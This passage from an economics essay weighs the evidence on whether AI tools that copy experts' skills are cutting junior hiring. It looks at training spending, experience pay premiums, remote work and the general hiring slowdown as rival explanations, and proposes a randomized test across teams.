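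Training budgets are even less informative. Training magazine's annual survey put US employers' spending at roughly $100 billion each year from 2022 to 2025. A firm could report higher spending after it stopped hiring trainees if it sent all its staff on a course about chatbots. The survey also omits the most expensive part of professional training, the time that experts spend correcting beginners' work. No official statistic records those hours, and firms have little reason to publish them.

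There are no good data on Garicano and Rayo's expertise leverage ratio. The closest available measure is the pay premium for experience, which should grow if AI replaces beginners and makes experts more productive. ADP data on base salaries show no clear widening of pay gaps by age, though starting pay for older recruits rose modestly faster in jobs exposed to AI.

Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found in early 2026 that AI exposure was associated with faster wage growth in occupations where experienced workers already earned much more than beginners, and with slower growth where they did not. This fits the idea that AI complements experience. But the study compares occupations with large and small experience premiums, and does not establish that the premium has grown. Testing that would require data on total pay, including bonuses, for people with different amounts of experience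 in the same job. Age is a rough substitute for experience, since a 45-year-old who has just changed careers would be counted as experienced.

### What a fall in junior hiring cannot show

A fall in junior hiring shows that employers want fewer trainees, but it cannot by itself show that the copying of experts' skill is the cause.

Remote work could also reduce junior hiring. Tacit knowledge is hard to pass on by video call, so a firm whose experts work from home gains less from hiring a beginner. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, reports research supporting this explanation. The jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs AI can do, as Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) points out for France. Lambert and Schindler found that controlling for remote work greatly weakened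 the link between AI and junior hiring in data from online profiles and job adverts. It made much less difference in the ADP data, and nobody has fully explained why.

A general slowdown also hits young people hardest, because they need to be hired, while older workers mostly need to keep their jobs. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, Canadian hiring rates in the three months to November 2025 were 22% below their 2017–2019 average, but layoffs were also 9% below theirs.

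Even when employers hire less because of AI, they may be acting on a forecast of what it will be able to do. Gizmodo notes that the heads of Shopify and Duolingo have told managers to consider AI before hiring a person. Such an order reduces hiring immediately, whether or not AI can yet do the work. If the forecast proves wrong, the firms may start hiring again, but by then they will be short of people with a few years' experience.

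Output offers a partial check, because a firm that has copied a skill should produce as much as before with fewer people. The French statistics office, INSEE (2026), reports that employment in computer programming has fallen over the past two years in both France and the United States, while the industry's value added has risen. Copying could explain this pattern, but so could the industry letting its workforce shrink after hiring too many people.

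A better test would take similar teams and randomly choose some to receive an AI system trained on experts' work. Researchers would then count how many beginners each team hired and how many hours its experts spent teaching them. The customer-support study has data on which agents had the AI, and the payroll studies have data on hiring, but none of them has both.
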